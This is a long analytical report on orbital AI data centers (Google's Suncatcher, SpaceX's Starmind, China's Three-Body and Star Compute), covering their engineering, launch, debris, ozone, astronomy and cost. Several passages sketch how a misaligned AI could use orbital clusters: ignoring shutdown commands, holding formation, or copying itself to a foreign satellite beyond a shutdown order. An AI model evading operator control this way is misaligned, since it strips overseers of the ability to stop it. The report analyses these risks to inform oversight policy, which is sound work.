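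Heat pipes carry heat from the chips to radiators, but they cannot keep up with continuous work. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an NPR report that Google will run the chips for 15 minutes at a time, then shut them down to cool. Even if the pauses were as short as the runs, the chips would be idle half the time. The limit comes from this satellite rather than from physics, since a radiator at 60 °C needs less than a square meter to shed a kilowatt. But Travis Beals, who leads the project, said the radiators are already among the heaviest parts on board, as Rojas reports. Starcloud's case involved the same mass problem. Beals's team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips.

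The first result came at the end of October. Beals announced it in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026) as the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. Google had asked its Gemma 4 model to write a haiku about being in space, and the model replied with three lines beginning "Blue marble below". Hüber reports in *Projekt Suncatcher* that Google had put the TPUs into operation.

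The "first" applies only to TPUs, since Starcloud had already run a Gemma model on its Nvidia chip. Google's test adds a second type of data-center chip that survived launch and works in orbit, this time with four on one satellite. The haiku is weak evidence of reliability, because a chip can answer a single prompt correctly and still make a silent error every few weeks. The measurements of radiation, temperature and launch stress that Google said it would collect will be more useful.

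### What a successful year would prove

Rojas quotes Beals calling the satellite "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. If the chips have as much shielding as the design assumes, four of them computing without a break for a year would receive a combined 600 rads, enough for about 35 silent errors at the published error rates. Pauses for cooling would reduce that number, perhaps by half or more. The remaining errors would still be enough for a rough check on the rate measured in the proton beam, provided Google gives the chips calculations whose answers it already knows. Google could then tell if the rate in orbit was several times higher.

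A year is too short to test how the chips age, because each would absorb only about 150 rads, a thirteenth of the dose at which the memory first showed irregularities in the beam. Google also couldn't learn much about the annual failure rate from four chips. If 9% of chips fail each year, as Forethought assumes, there is a 69% chance that all four will survive the year, so their survival would not show that the assumption is too pessimistic.

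The prototype cannot test the laser links because it has no second satellite to connect to. In November 2025, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) promised two prototype satellites by early 2027 that would test the chips and use laser links to share AI work. Google instead launched one satellite in 2026, and Rojas reports that it plans to launch two more in 2027 to test the connection between them. The 2026 launch gave Google an early look at the chips, but the project's main idea of linking satellites to share AI work remains untested in space.

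A successful test with two satellites would be a real advance, because they would have to hold a beam between them while moving and pass data much faster than the 100 gigabits per second of today's best commercial links. If the link reached several terabits per second for months, that would remove the main doubt about the link calculations. The test would not show that 81 satellites can fly 100 meters apart, because each satellite in a pair has only one other to avoid. With only a few chips on each satellite, it also would not show whether a large training run could survive an uncorrectable memory error every 15 minutes.

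Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list cooling, repair, and fast communication with the ground as the other unsolved problems. Their simplest answer to repair is to launch spare chips, which adds mass. For communication, they cite a NASA laser mission that sent 200 gigabits per second from orbit to the ground in 2023. They say radio is enough for a pilot project, and requests for text need little bandwidth, so the ground link is the least urgent of the three. Cooling is the most urgent, because a data center has to run its chips around the clock. To learn how much a useful cluster would weigh, Google would need a satellite that computes at full power for months, with tens of kilowatts instead of one. Google's cost argument depends on that weight and on launch prices falling to $200 per kilogram, which it thinks is possible by the mid-2030s.

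The links also affect how much a misaligned AI could do in orbit. On separate satellites, it could use only models that fit on one satellite's chips, or divide its work into pieces that rarely need to communicate. A cluster joined by terabit links could run a much larger model as a single system. Operators could break up the cluster by switching off the lasers or steering the satellites apart, but only if the satellites carried out the commands. If they didn't, the cluster could keep its formation for as long as its control software worked and its thrusters had propellant. If the estimate of less than 3 meters per second per year is right, holding formation would use so little propellant that operators couldn't count on the cluster running out.

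## SpaceX's Starmind: a plan for a million satellites

Starmind is SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million satellites, each carrying a full rack of chips and working as a large computer by itself. Google instead wants to build a large computer in orbit by flying small satellites close together. The largest constellation in orbit today, SpaceX's Starlink internet network, has about 11,000 satellites (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). The FCC authorized Starmind in November 2026, but none of its satellites has flown yet.

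SpaceX merged with xAI in early 2026, so one company now builds the rocket, the satellites and the AI models that would run on them. It can fill the first satellites with its own computing work before it has any outside customers. Anthropic, which competes with xAI, has also expressed non-binding interest in computing in orbit.

### Where the satellites would fly

SpaceX applied for its license on January 30, 2026. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would orbit 500 to 2,000 kilometers above Earth. In the application, SpaceX called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star.

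The March 2026 reply to objectors, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), is more concrete. It gives a representative layout, which SpaceX may still change:

| Altitude | Tilt to the equator | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | about 30° | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | 97–98° (sun-synchronous) | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | about 30° | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | about 99° (sun-synchronous) | 253,858 |

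The sun-synchronous half consists of 44 rings, each with more than 11,000 satellites spaced 4 kilometers apart. If SpaceX puts these rings in dawn-dusk orbits, their satellites will have almost constant sunlight.

The other half of SpaceX's layout would use orbits tilted only 30 degrees. At these altitudes, a satellite in such an orbit crosses the Earth's shadow on every lap and spends roughly a fifth to a third of its time there. It would need batteries, which add mass, or its chips would have to stop while it was in shadow. The usual argument for orbit, that the Sun always shines there, therefore applies to only half of the layout.

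SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its deadlines for deploying a constellation and the bond that normally backs them. One million satellites is therefore a maximum that SpaceX is not committing to reach, and the company says it will start with far fewer.

Nearly all traffic would travel by laser to Starlink satellites and from there to SpaceX's ground stations. The design includes a backup command radio, which SpaceX intends to use only to troubleshoot a failed laser link. Unlike Starcloud, which would rely on other companies' networks, SpaceX would own every link between its satellites and the ground, so a government that wanted to isolate the satellites would have to work through SpaceX.

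### Kyber Galaxy: 72 GPUs in one box

In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would carry an optimized version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs so that software can treat them as one machine. On December 1 Nvidia (2026) presented that version as Kyber Galaxy, which it is designing with SpaceX. Nvidia describes it as a reference design for the whole space industry, so other companies may use it too. It would mainly run inference, including the analysis of satellite images near the satellites that collect them.

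TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that the box is about a third of the size and weight of the rack on the ground. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) says it weighs roughly half a tonne, has no internal cables and can recover from single-event errors.

Reports differ on the number of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed data to the GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026) gives 32, while The News International's *Nvidia takes AI computing to space with new supercomputer* (2026) gives 36. The second figure is almost certainly right, because Nvidia announced that Kyber Galaxy brings the Vera Rubin NVL72 to orbit, and the ground version of that system has 36 CPUs.

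A Rubin GPU draws roughly 2 kilowatts, so 72 of them need about 150 kilowatts, excluding CPUs. Generating that much power takes about 500 square meters of solar panel with 22% efficient silicon cells. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the size of a Starmind satellite as 70 to 75 meters, so a panel that long would have to be about 7 meters wide. The radiators would need at least 120 square meters if they ran at 60 °C and absorbed no outside heat.

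A million such satellites would have 150 gigawatts of computing power. That is more than the combined power of all the new data centers that forecasters expect on the ground by 2030. A Kardashev II civilization would use the Sun's entire output, which is more than a million billion times as much.

### What one satellite could run by itself

The size of the model a machine can run depends mainly on the machine's memory, because all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to be loaded at once. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so 72 of them have about 20.7 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, a common setting for inference, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte. A model ten times that size would fill about half of the memory and leave the rest for the text it is working on.

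The leading AI companies do not publish the size of their models, but any model in use today would probably fit on one satellite. That satellite could run the model for many users, or many copies of an AI agent, without relying on other satellites.

It could not train one, because a training run that keeps 100,000 GPUs busy for three months would take 72 GPUs more than 300 years. It could still adjust an existing model with a modest amount of extra training, which needs far less computing.

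Radiation would regularly interrupt the work, though for inference this would be only a nuisance. If Rubin GPUs failed at the rate Google measured for its TPUs, a satellite with 72 of them would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 36 hours and nearly two silent errors a day. The real rate could be several times higher, because a Rubin GPU has nine times as much memory as the chip Google tested and half of Starmind would fly more than 900 kilometers up, where radiation is stronger.

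A Starmind satellite would be more useful to a misaligned AI than anything else that companies plan to put in orbit. Breaking the laser links between Google's satellites would shrink the model they could run together, but each Starmind satellite could still run a frontier model without its links. Breaking Starmind's links would still matter a great deal, because an AI that cannot send anything to the ground can do little there.

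### Musk's arithmetic

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described a goal of launching a million tonnes of satellites a year. At 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, that would add 100 gigawatts a year.

At 100 kilowatts per tonne, the satellite can weigh 10 kilograms for each kilowatt. Kyber Galaxy would take up 3.3 of those kilograms if it weighs half a tonne and draws 150 kilowatts. Forethought's range for advanced radiators adds about 3 to 6. That leaves between 1 and 4 kilograms for 3.3 square meters of solar panel and for the satellite's body, lasers, thrusters and propellant. Even if the panels took up all of it, they could weigh at most about 1.2 kilograms per square meter, half as much as a sheet of glass one millimeter thick. With the heaviest radiators in Forethought's range, they could weigh only about 0.2 kilograms per square meter.

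The figure looks barely possible, and it depends on radiators that nobody has flown. Starcloud's planned Starcloud-3 would weigh 15 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh 1.5 million tonnes.

The number of flights is the larger problem. SpaceX plans to launch the satellites on Starship, the largest rocket ever built. At 150 tonnes per flight, launching a million tonnes a year would take about 6,700 flights, or 18 a day. Wall reports that Musk wants 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, or more than one an hour.

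Starship's last three flights took off on July 24, September 28 and November 13, 2026, an average of 56 days apart, which is a pace of six or seven a year. Musk's calculation would require about a thousand times as many. To reach 10,000 a year by 2030, SpaceX would have to multiply the rate by more than six every year for four years. Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX flies most often, first flew in 2010 and made about 165 flights in 2025.

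A smaller payload could widen the gap. Starship carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites on each of its two orbital flights. If each satellite weighs about two tonnes, the load was around 50 tonnes, a third of the payload assumed in the calculation. At 50 tonnes per flight, launching a million tonnes a year would take 20,000 flights.

### Starship in December 2026

Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called Ship, and SpaceX wants to recover and refly both. Ship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on the rocket's 14th test flight. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) describes how close the flight came to missing that goal. One of Ship's six engines shut down during ascent, and SpaceX announced that Ship would not go to orbit, then reversed the decision about ten minutes later. Ship released its satellites at about 275 kilometers, and SpaceX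 ended the mission after less than two orbits instead of the planned six.

The next flight went much better. Ship took off on November 13, circled the Earth 14 times and after 22.5 hours returned to its launch site in Texas, where two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. No spacecraft had ever been caught at its launch site after returning from orbit, according to *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026). The booster was supposed to return to the tower too, but it diverted itself into the Gulf after an alarm. SpaceX is still investigating the cause.

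This milestone removes one of the main doubts about the rocket, which was whether the upper stage could survive re-entry and land precisely enough to be reused. SpaceX has now caught three boosters and one Ship. It has reflown boosters twice, but it has never reflown a Ship or recovered both stages from the same flight. The Ship it caught will go on display as a museum piece, according to *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'* (Wall, 2026).

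The heat shield is the part to watch, because a rocket that flies every day cannot spend weeks having the tiles that protect it during re-entry inspected and replaced. Before the catch, Dan Rasky, a former NASA engineer who studied heat shield materials for nearly four decades, called Ship's present design a "dead-end" for rapid reuse (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). After the catch, Musk inspected the whole shield and said it had held up well, but that the vehicle would need weeks of refurbishment before it could fly again (凤凰网, 2026, *马斯克：星舰42号飞船翻修数周后或可复飞*). Photographs show a missing tile and what may be cracks (Lausson, 2026, *Ship 42*).

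The two assessments are compatible, because Musk was describing a vehicle that survived and Rasky was asking how soon one could fly again. At 18 flights a day and three weeks of refurbishment, SpaceX would need about 380 Ships in rotation. If each Ship could fly again the next day, SpaceX would need about 20. SpaceX could build hundreds of Ships, but launching with a fleet that large would cost far more per kilogram than with the one Musk has in mind.

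SpaceX also needs Starship for other missions. It wants 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites, and NASA is counting on a version of the rocket to land astronauts on the Moon from 2028. Those landings require refueling in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet tried. SpaceX is preparing launch sites in Florida and Louisiana in addition to Texas. With three sites, each would have to launch every four hours to reach 18 flights a day.

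### Two to three years, or ten

In early 2026 Musk predicted that space would become the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years, so by early 2029 at the latest. In an August post reproduced by the technology site KOCPC, he wrote that the first satellite would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028".

Estimates from outside SpaceX are later. Forethought and Leicht expect the shift around 2030 or later, and Google's researchers, who want the idea to work, think launches could become cheap enough by the mid-2030s.

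Musk's recent record suggests that SpaceX does what he predicts, but late. In early August he said that SpaceX would try to catch Ship on its next flight, in late August. That flight slipped to late September, and the catch was moved to the following flight. It succeeded in mid-November, two and a half months late. In September Musk had given the catch a 50–60% chance. He now expects to refly both stages by early 2027 and to achieve rapid reuse later that year.

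However, a delay of months on one test is weak evidence about a plan that needs a thousandfold increase. At Musk's 100 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt in orbit weighs 10,000 tonnes, which would take 67 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each, or 200 carrying 50. SpaceX has already flown Falcon 9 about that many times in a year. One gigawatt in orbit around 2030 is therefore plausible if Starship's reuse goes well, and it would be a very large data center by today's standards. To launch 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have to fly rockets on something like an airline's schedule, and no outside estimate puts that within this decade.

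### Collisions

Amazon, its sister company Blue Origin and the satellite operator Viasat, which all compete with SpaceX, objected that a million satellites would crowd low Earth orbit. NASA, which is not a competitor, asked about collisions, debris, disposal and the effect on its own missions.

SpaceX replied that the constellation would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It calculated this by adding up the volumes of one-kilometer-wide tubes around each orbit. The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage is a poor measure of the risk because satellites move at about 7.5 kilometers per second and sweep through a great deal of space.

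The lower half of the layout would put about 495,000 satellites in a layer 58 kilometers thick, or one for every 74,000 cubic kilometers. Suppose one of them fails and tumbles, with on average half of its 500 square meters facing oncoming satellites, which it meets at about 7 kilometers per second. It would sweep out 55,000 cubic kilometers in a year. By this rough calculation, it would hit about three other satellites every four years if none of them moved out of its way.

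The other satellites would move out of the way. SpaceX has more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience with avoiding collisions, starts maneuvers at a lower level of risk than other operators and shares its satellites' positions about once an hour. But the calculation means that the constellation is safe only as long as its satellites keep maneuvering. Anything that stopped them would be far more dangerous than in today's Starlink network, whether it was a software fault, an attack or an attempt to shut down the whole constellation that disabled the thrusters along with the chips.

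The number of satellites that would fail in orbit is uncertain. If SpaceX failed to dispose of 1% of the million, it would leave 10,000 dead satellites, and 0.1% would leave 1,000. SpaceX points out that only one of its satellites now in orbit is inactive, but Starlink satellites fly mostly below 600 kilometers, where thin air drags a dead one down within a few years. Starmind's would fly at 700 to 1,000 kilometers, and Starcloud estimates that a dead satellite at 850 kilometers would stay up for 16 years. SpaceX plans to release new satellites low and check them before they climb, which should catch early failures but not those that happen years later.

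Amazon also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that it has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without significant trouble finding a launch window, and that limiting the number of orbital planes leaves gaps for rockets to pass through. Its experience with Starlink is relevant, but that constellation is about a hundredth the size of the planned one.

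### Burning up 550 satellites a day

Operators normally dispose of old satellites by letting them burn up in the atmosphere. If Starmind's satellites lasted five years, like the chips inside them, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day. Musk's ratio implies that a 150-kilowatt satellite weighs 1.5 tonnes, so disposing of the old ones would put more than 800 tonnes a day into the upper atmosphere. Meteoric dust adds some tens of tonnes a day and contains little aluminum. Satellites contain far more aluminum, which burns into fine particles of alumina that may help destroy ozone.

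SpaceX says the FCC has already found such effects insignificant, based on European Space Agency studies, and that a federal appeals court upheld the finding. But that decision concerned thousands of satellites, so it cannot settle what would happen with a hundred times as many. SpaceX more or less concedes this elsewhere in the same reply, where it acknowledges gaps in the science and promises to start with a small number of satellites, measure the effects and adjust before expanding. It also offers to time some re-entries so that scientists can observe them.

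SpaceX cites a 2022 report from the US Government Accountability Office, which found that rocket launches reduce total stratospheric ozone by much less than 0.1%. But the world made fewer than 200 orbital launches that year, and Musk's calculation implies 6,700 a year.

SpaceX has a stronger legal case. It argues that the federal statute on environmental review excludes activities whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, and that the Federal Aviation Administration already reviews launches. If both arguments hold, no agency has to assess the re-entry of a million satellites before the first ones fly.

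### The night sky

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a smaller number is brighter and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100. The faintest stars visible to the naked eye are around magnitude 6. SpaceX aims to keep Starmind's satellites at magnitude 7 or fainter, the threshold that the International Astronomical Union and other scientific bodies recommend.

The brightness goal is difficult to meet for a satellite with 500 square meters of panel. A flat sheet of that size that scattered 1% of the sunlight evenly would shine at about magnitude 2 when seen face-on from 700 kilometers away, about as bright as the North Star and 100 times brighter than the goal. SpaceX therefore has to keep the lit side of the panels turned away from people on the ground. This is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit, where the panels face the Sun and observers on the night side see mostly their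 backs. It is harder for the half of the constellation in tilted orbits, because an observer looking away from the sunset can see satellites whose lit faces point toward the ground. SpaceX says it is testing ways to shade the satellites' bodies, radiators and panels or to angle them away.

Even at magnitude 7, the satellites would affect telescopes. On average, about 58,000 would be above the horizon at any place. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs a patch of sky 3.5 degrees wide in exposures of about 30 seconds. If the million satellites were spread evenly around the globe and all in sunlight, about 20 would cross each picture taken straight overhead. The observatory's location would make this worse, because it is at 30 degrees south, and satellites in orbits tilted 30 degrees spend more time near that latitude, where they turn back, than over the equator.

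The radiators are a separate problem because they glow in the infrared even without sunlight, and infrared telescopes can detect that glow. SpaceX acknowledges this, notes that no accepted limits exist, and has started work on predictive models with the National Science Foundation.

All of these measures are voluntary. The FCC has no rules on how bright a satellite may be, and SpaceX told the FCC that the agency has no authority to make any.

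## China's Three-Body Computing Constellation

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation processes data collected in space so that less of it has to be sent to the ground, whereas the American projects would run AI in orbit mainly for people on the ground. Its first 12 satellites launched in May 2025, before any of the American projects had flown. The constellation and a closely related Chinese program have now put 22 satellites in orbit, while Starcloud and Google have launched one each.

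### Two programs that share their first satellites

Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute in Hangzhou, leads the Three-Body constellation. ADA Space, a satellite maker in Chengdu also known as Guoxing Aerospace, leads a program called Star Compute. The first 12 satellites are part of both programs. ADA Space built the satellite platform, and Zhejiang Lab supplied the computers and the links between satellites, according to CGTN (2025).

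English-language reports often confuse the two plans. Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space*, for example, describes Three-Body as a future fleet of 2,800 satellites, but that is ADA Space's target for Star Compute. Zhejiang Lab plans 1,000 satellites for Three-Body by about 2032, with a combined 1,000 POPS (one POPS is a thousand trillion operations per second), according to 戴 (2026), who reported from the lab's control room in *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转*.

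The figure most often quoted for the first satellites is 744 trillion operations per second each, which 戴 gives as the maximum for a single satellite. Twelve satellites at that speed would reach 8.9 quadrillion operations per second (POPS), but the usual total is 5 POPS, so the average must be a little over half the maximum. Nvidia rates one H100 at about 4 POPS for 8-bit calculations, which are what such figures normally count. All 12 satellites together therefore have slightly more computing power than Starcloud's single H100. The satellites exchange data by laser at up to 100 gigabits per second, according to Fast Feed's news digest *China begins assembling its supercomputer in space*. That matches the best commercial links.

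Two more Three-Body satellites launched on July 24, 2026. One carries weather models and the other a GPU from the Chinese chip designer MetaX (沐曦), according to 汪 and 盛 (2026), in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*. On October 14, ADA Space launched eight Star Compute satellites into a dawn-dusk orbit, and it says the program now has about 50 POPS. Published figures add up to about 49, including the original 5 POPS. One of the new satellites is rated at 32 POPS, and the Shanghai company 东方天算 (2026) built computers of about 2 POPS each for six others. Nearly two-thirds of the program's computing power is therefore on one satellite, and the total is about the same as that of a dozen H100s.

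### Qwen3: from answering questions to training

In January 2026 ADA Space announced that it had uploaded Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open language models, to its first satellites and run it there. China Daily (2026) quotes a company executive calling this the first deployment of a general-purpose model to a working constellation. The claim holds only for constellations, since Starcloud was running a Google model on its single satellite at about the same time. Xinhua's *From ground to orbit* (2026) dates the upload to November 2025 and says that a complete run took less than two minutes. That is slow for a chatbot, but the upload showed that operators can put a new model on a satellite long after launch.

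One of the October satellites trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds, updating all of its parameters, while the model's error fell steadily. 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026) carries the company's announcement, which credits the tests to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy's confirmation is better evidence than the company's word, but the academy has an interest in the result because it belongs to the industry ministry and leads a committee that promotes space computing.

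The training was modest, because in 45 minutes the satellite can only adjust a finished model. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the version with 32 billion parameters needed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the satellite almost seven years at its full rated speed.

The cooling result matters more. ADA Space says that a liquid loop and a large unfolding radiator can support 10 kilowatts of computing continuously. If the chips drew that much throughout the run, they released 27 megajoules, enough to heat 300 kilograms of aluminum by 100 °C. The satellite could not have absorbed all that heat, so the radiator must have shed much of it. Google's prototype has about a tenth of the power and runs for 15 minutes at a time, and Starcloud will not fly its 8-kilowatt satellites until 2027. On the published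 evidence, ADA Space is ahead in cooling AI chips in orbit, though it has not yet reported a run of days or weeks.

### Processing data where it is collected

An imaging satellite in low orbit can contact ground stations only four to eight times a day, for 5 to 10 minutes each time, as an industry executive explained to 杨 (2025), in *从“天数地算”到“天数天算” 算力新基建启航太空新时代*. That gives it between 20 and 80 minutes a day to send everything down. eHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) puts the output of one such satellite at about 0.1 petabytes a day. Sending all of it in 80 minutes would take

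8 × 10¹⁴ bits ÷ 4,800 seconds ≈ 170 gigabits per second,

and in 20 minutes four times as much. Radio links to the ground usually carry a few gigabits per second at most. Zhejiang Lab's Li Chao says that up to 90% of the data generated in space is lost.

A computer on the satellite can discard useless data and send down only the result. Two of the first 12 satellites carry detectors for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant explosions. By classifying the bursts on board, they cut the data sent down from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, according to 戴. In November 2025, the constellation spotted a fire in northwestern China while taking routine pictures and marked the flames and smoke without help from the ground. In February 2026, three satellites passed data among themselves to map water under ice, according to *三体计算星座* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026). Each demonstration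 covered a single task, and the reports come from state media or the lab's partners, but small models can easily do these tasks.

This work needs little power. At an H100's efficiency, the 1,000 POPS that Zhejiang Lab plans for its entire constellation would draw about 175 kilowatts, little more than one Starmind satellite. It can also be worthwhile at today's launch prices, because a satellite that processes its own images saves data that would otherwise be lost, while a company that sells ordinary computing from orbit has to compete with data centers on the ground. *一箭十星！浙产火箭朱雀二号送“算力”上天，太空计算时代真的来了* (翁, 2026) similarly describes the purpose as filling gaps that computing on the ground cannot cover.

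ADA Space plans to launch 2,800 satellites, of which 2,400 would run models and 400 would train them. This plan is much closer to what Starcloud and SpaceX want to do. In March 2026 the company used its satellites to direct two robots on Earth by voice command, according to China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit* (2026). The robots needed stronger antennas to receive the satellites' signals. ADA Space also opened a cloud service for businesses that month.

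### Chinese plans for large-scale compute

Star Compute is meant to reach about 1,000 satellites before 2030 and all 2,800 by 2035. ADA Space gives the final capacity only by order of magnitude, as hundreds of thousands of petaflops for inference and a million for training. If inference capacity is 100,000 petaflops, the low end of that range, the full constellation would need about 190 megawatts at an H100's efficiency, or less with newer chips. That is about as much power as one large AI site on the ground uses, or about 1% of Starcloud's plan. Each training satellite would need almost 80 times the computing power of the best one flying now.

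Orbital Chenguang is the largest Chinese plan by power. A Beijing institute and its associated company lead the project with the city government's support. They want to build a centralized data center of more than a gigawatt in a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 kilometers up, according to the consultancy 鼎唯咨询's report *中国太空算力战略部署研究报告* (2025). As of December 2025, the project's first test satellite had been built and was due to launch by early 2026.

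| Project | Leader | Satellites launched by December 2026 | Goal | Approximate computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Body | Zhejiang Lab | 14 | 1,000 satellites by about 2032 | 0.2 megawatts |
| Star Compute | ADA Space | 20, including 12 shared with Three-Body | 2,800 satellites by 2035 | 190 megawatts |
| Orbital Chenguang | Beijing institute and company | Test satellite built by December 2025 | One centralized system | More than 1,000 megawatts |

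东方天算 announced another constellation, called Pearl, in September 2026. An official of the China National Space Administration told Xinhua that China had also begun a feasibility study for a constellation of AI computing satellites.

### Rockets and ground stations

The main problem for Chinese companies is that satellites are waiting for launches, Gong Shengping, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, said in December 2025, according to 杨 and 王's *竞逐天穹 商业航天发力下半场* (2025). ADA Space, for example, had planned to have more than 50 computing satellites in orbit by the end of 2025, but a year later its Star Compute project has 20. 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划03组卫星顺利下线* (2026) reports that five more left the factory in November and await launch. ADA Space expects its first 100 by 2028, which would leave about 900 for the following year or two.

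The shortage affects the small satellites much less than the large projects. ADA Space sought a rocket to carry the 14 satellites of its third group, which weigh three tonnes in total. At 14 satellites per launch, 1,000 satellites would take about 70 launches, which China could manage over several years. Orbital Chenguang's gigawatt data center would weigh 15,000 tonnes at the 15 kilograms per kilowatt planned for Starcloud-3, and would take 5,000 three-tonne launches. It therefore needs a much larger rocket. Forethought does not expect Long March 9, a Chinese rocket designed to lift 150 tonnes, to fly before 2030 to 2033, and even Long March 9 would need 100 flights. Chinese computing in orbit on a gigawatt scale is therefore unlikely before the mid-2030s.

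*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, counts 18 tracking and command stations that other countries have agreed to host for China. It describes them as parts of an intelligence network that Three-Body would strengthen. It also argues that a shortage of computing cannot be the motive, because China uses only 20–30% of its data center capacity on the ground. That argument is persuasive as far as electricity goes. The evidence for a military purpose is weaker, because it comes mostly from China's general space doctrine and not from anything the satellites have done. Still, a model that finds fires in images could be retrained to find ships, and 汪 and 盛 list security monitoring among the uses of the weather satellite's forecasts.

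The foreign stations would give outsiders little control over the satellites. Host countries do help, as Zhejiang Lab's partners received the original satellites' first signals in Argentina. But satellites in near-polar orbits also pass over China several times a day and can relay data to one another by laser. Chinese operators could still command them if every host country closed its station, though less often.

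### Why a limit would need Beijing

Every legal control that the United States has over orbital compute depends on an American company, license or customer. Neither an American court's injunction nor the bill to let the Secretary of Homeland Security order AI models stopped would bind ADA Space. China is responsible for these satellites under the Outer Space Treaty. Chip exports give the United States some influence, but the MetaX chip launched in July shows that Chinese designers can supply chips for at least small satellites.

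China's planning agency must approve satellites before a company builds them, and the industry ministry licenses their radio frequencies. In February 2025, the planning agency approved 60 satellites for ADA Space, far short of the planned 2,800. If the Chinese government agreed to a limit, it could enforce it by withholding approvals well before launch.

A rule that applied only to American companies might be worthwhile for the next several years, while SpaceX is the only company with a rocket large enough to put gigawatts of computing in orbit. After that, the rule would mostly affect whose satellites do the computing. If a misaligned AI could copy itself to a Chinese satellite, an American shutdown order couldn't stop it, and the United States would have to ask Beijing for help or attack the satellite. Today's satellites could hold only small models, so this is a problem for the 2030s.

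The United States and China have different reasons to agree to a limit on total power. China would give up little now, since Three-Body needs only kilowatts and China is behind in launch. The United States would give up a great deal because it is ahead. China will have more to give up if its rockets catch up. *Space race or space divide*, an essay in The Space Review, reports that no international body has taken up the question and calls for a moratorium on large-scale orbital data centers until an inclusive framework exists. It warns that rich countries will fill the useful orbits, a concern that might lead countries with no interest in AI safety to support a limit too.

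Either side could check parts of such an agreement from outside. Telescopes and other satellites can photograph a satellite's solar panels, and the panels' area limits how much computing power it can have. A Starmind satellite, for example, would need about 500 square meters of panels with ordinary silicon cells, or perhaps a third less with better ones. Large panels don't prove that a satellite is computing, because radar and internet satellites also carry them. A warm radiator, visible in infrared, would be a further clue that the chips were running.

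None of this would show which model a satellite was running or whether its operators could still stop it. Whether operators can stop a model is already becoming a practical question, because one of the July satellites is testing an AI model that plans the satellite's tasks, manages its health and issues commands. To check either point, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and software before launch, which is a much larger concession than letting satellites be photographed in orbit. An agreement would also have to set its limit by power, because ADA Space's satellites carry both cameras and language models, and outsiders could not tell whether the chips were processing images or running a language model.

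## What orbit would have to cost: Forethought's model and its critics

Satellites meant to run large AI models for people on the ground have to compete with data centers there, unlike satellites that process their own images, so the plans for them depend on cost. In May 2026 Forethought estimated how far costs would have to fall. Its model estimates the cost of 1 gigawatt of computing for five years in three kinds of data center on the ground, and in orbit at three different launch costs.

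| Data center | Chips and servers ($B) | Everything else ($B) | Total ($B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 25.6 | 12.0 | 37.6 |
| Ground, own solar panels with gas backup | 25.6 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Ground, own solar panels and batteries only | 25.6 | 16.9 | 42.5 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 25.6 | 22.6 | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 25.6 | 9.4 | 35.0 |
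| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 25.6 | 4.7 | 30.3 |

The chips cost the same everywhere, so a company can save money in orbit only on everything else. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, it would save $1.8 billion compared with the cheapest option on the ground, or about 5% of the total. That saving would disappear if chips in orbit did 5% less useful work over their lives than the same chips on the ground. At $50 per kilogram, the company would save 18%.

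The orbital rows also assume better hardware as launch gets cheaper. Servers weigh 17% less than those on the ground in the $100 row and 54% less in the $50 row, and the radiators improve too. Cheaper launch therefore explains only part of the fall from $48.2 billion to $30.3 billion.

### Where the $250 threshold comes from

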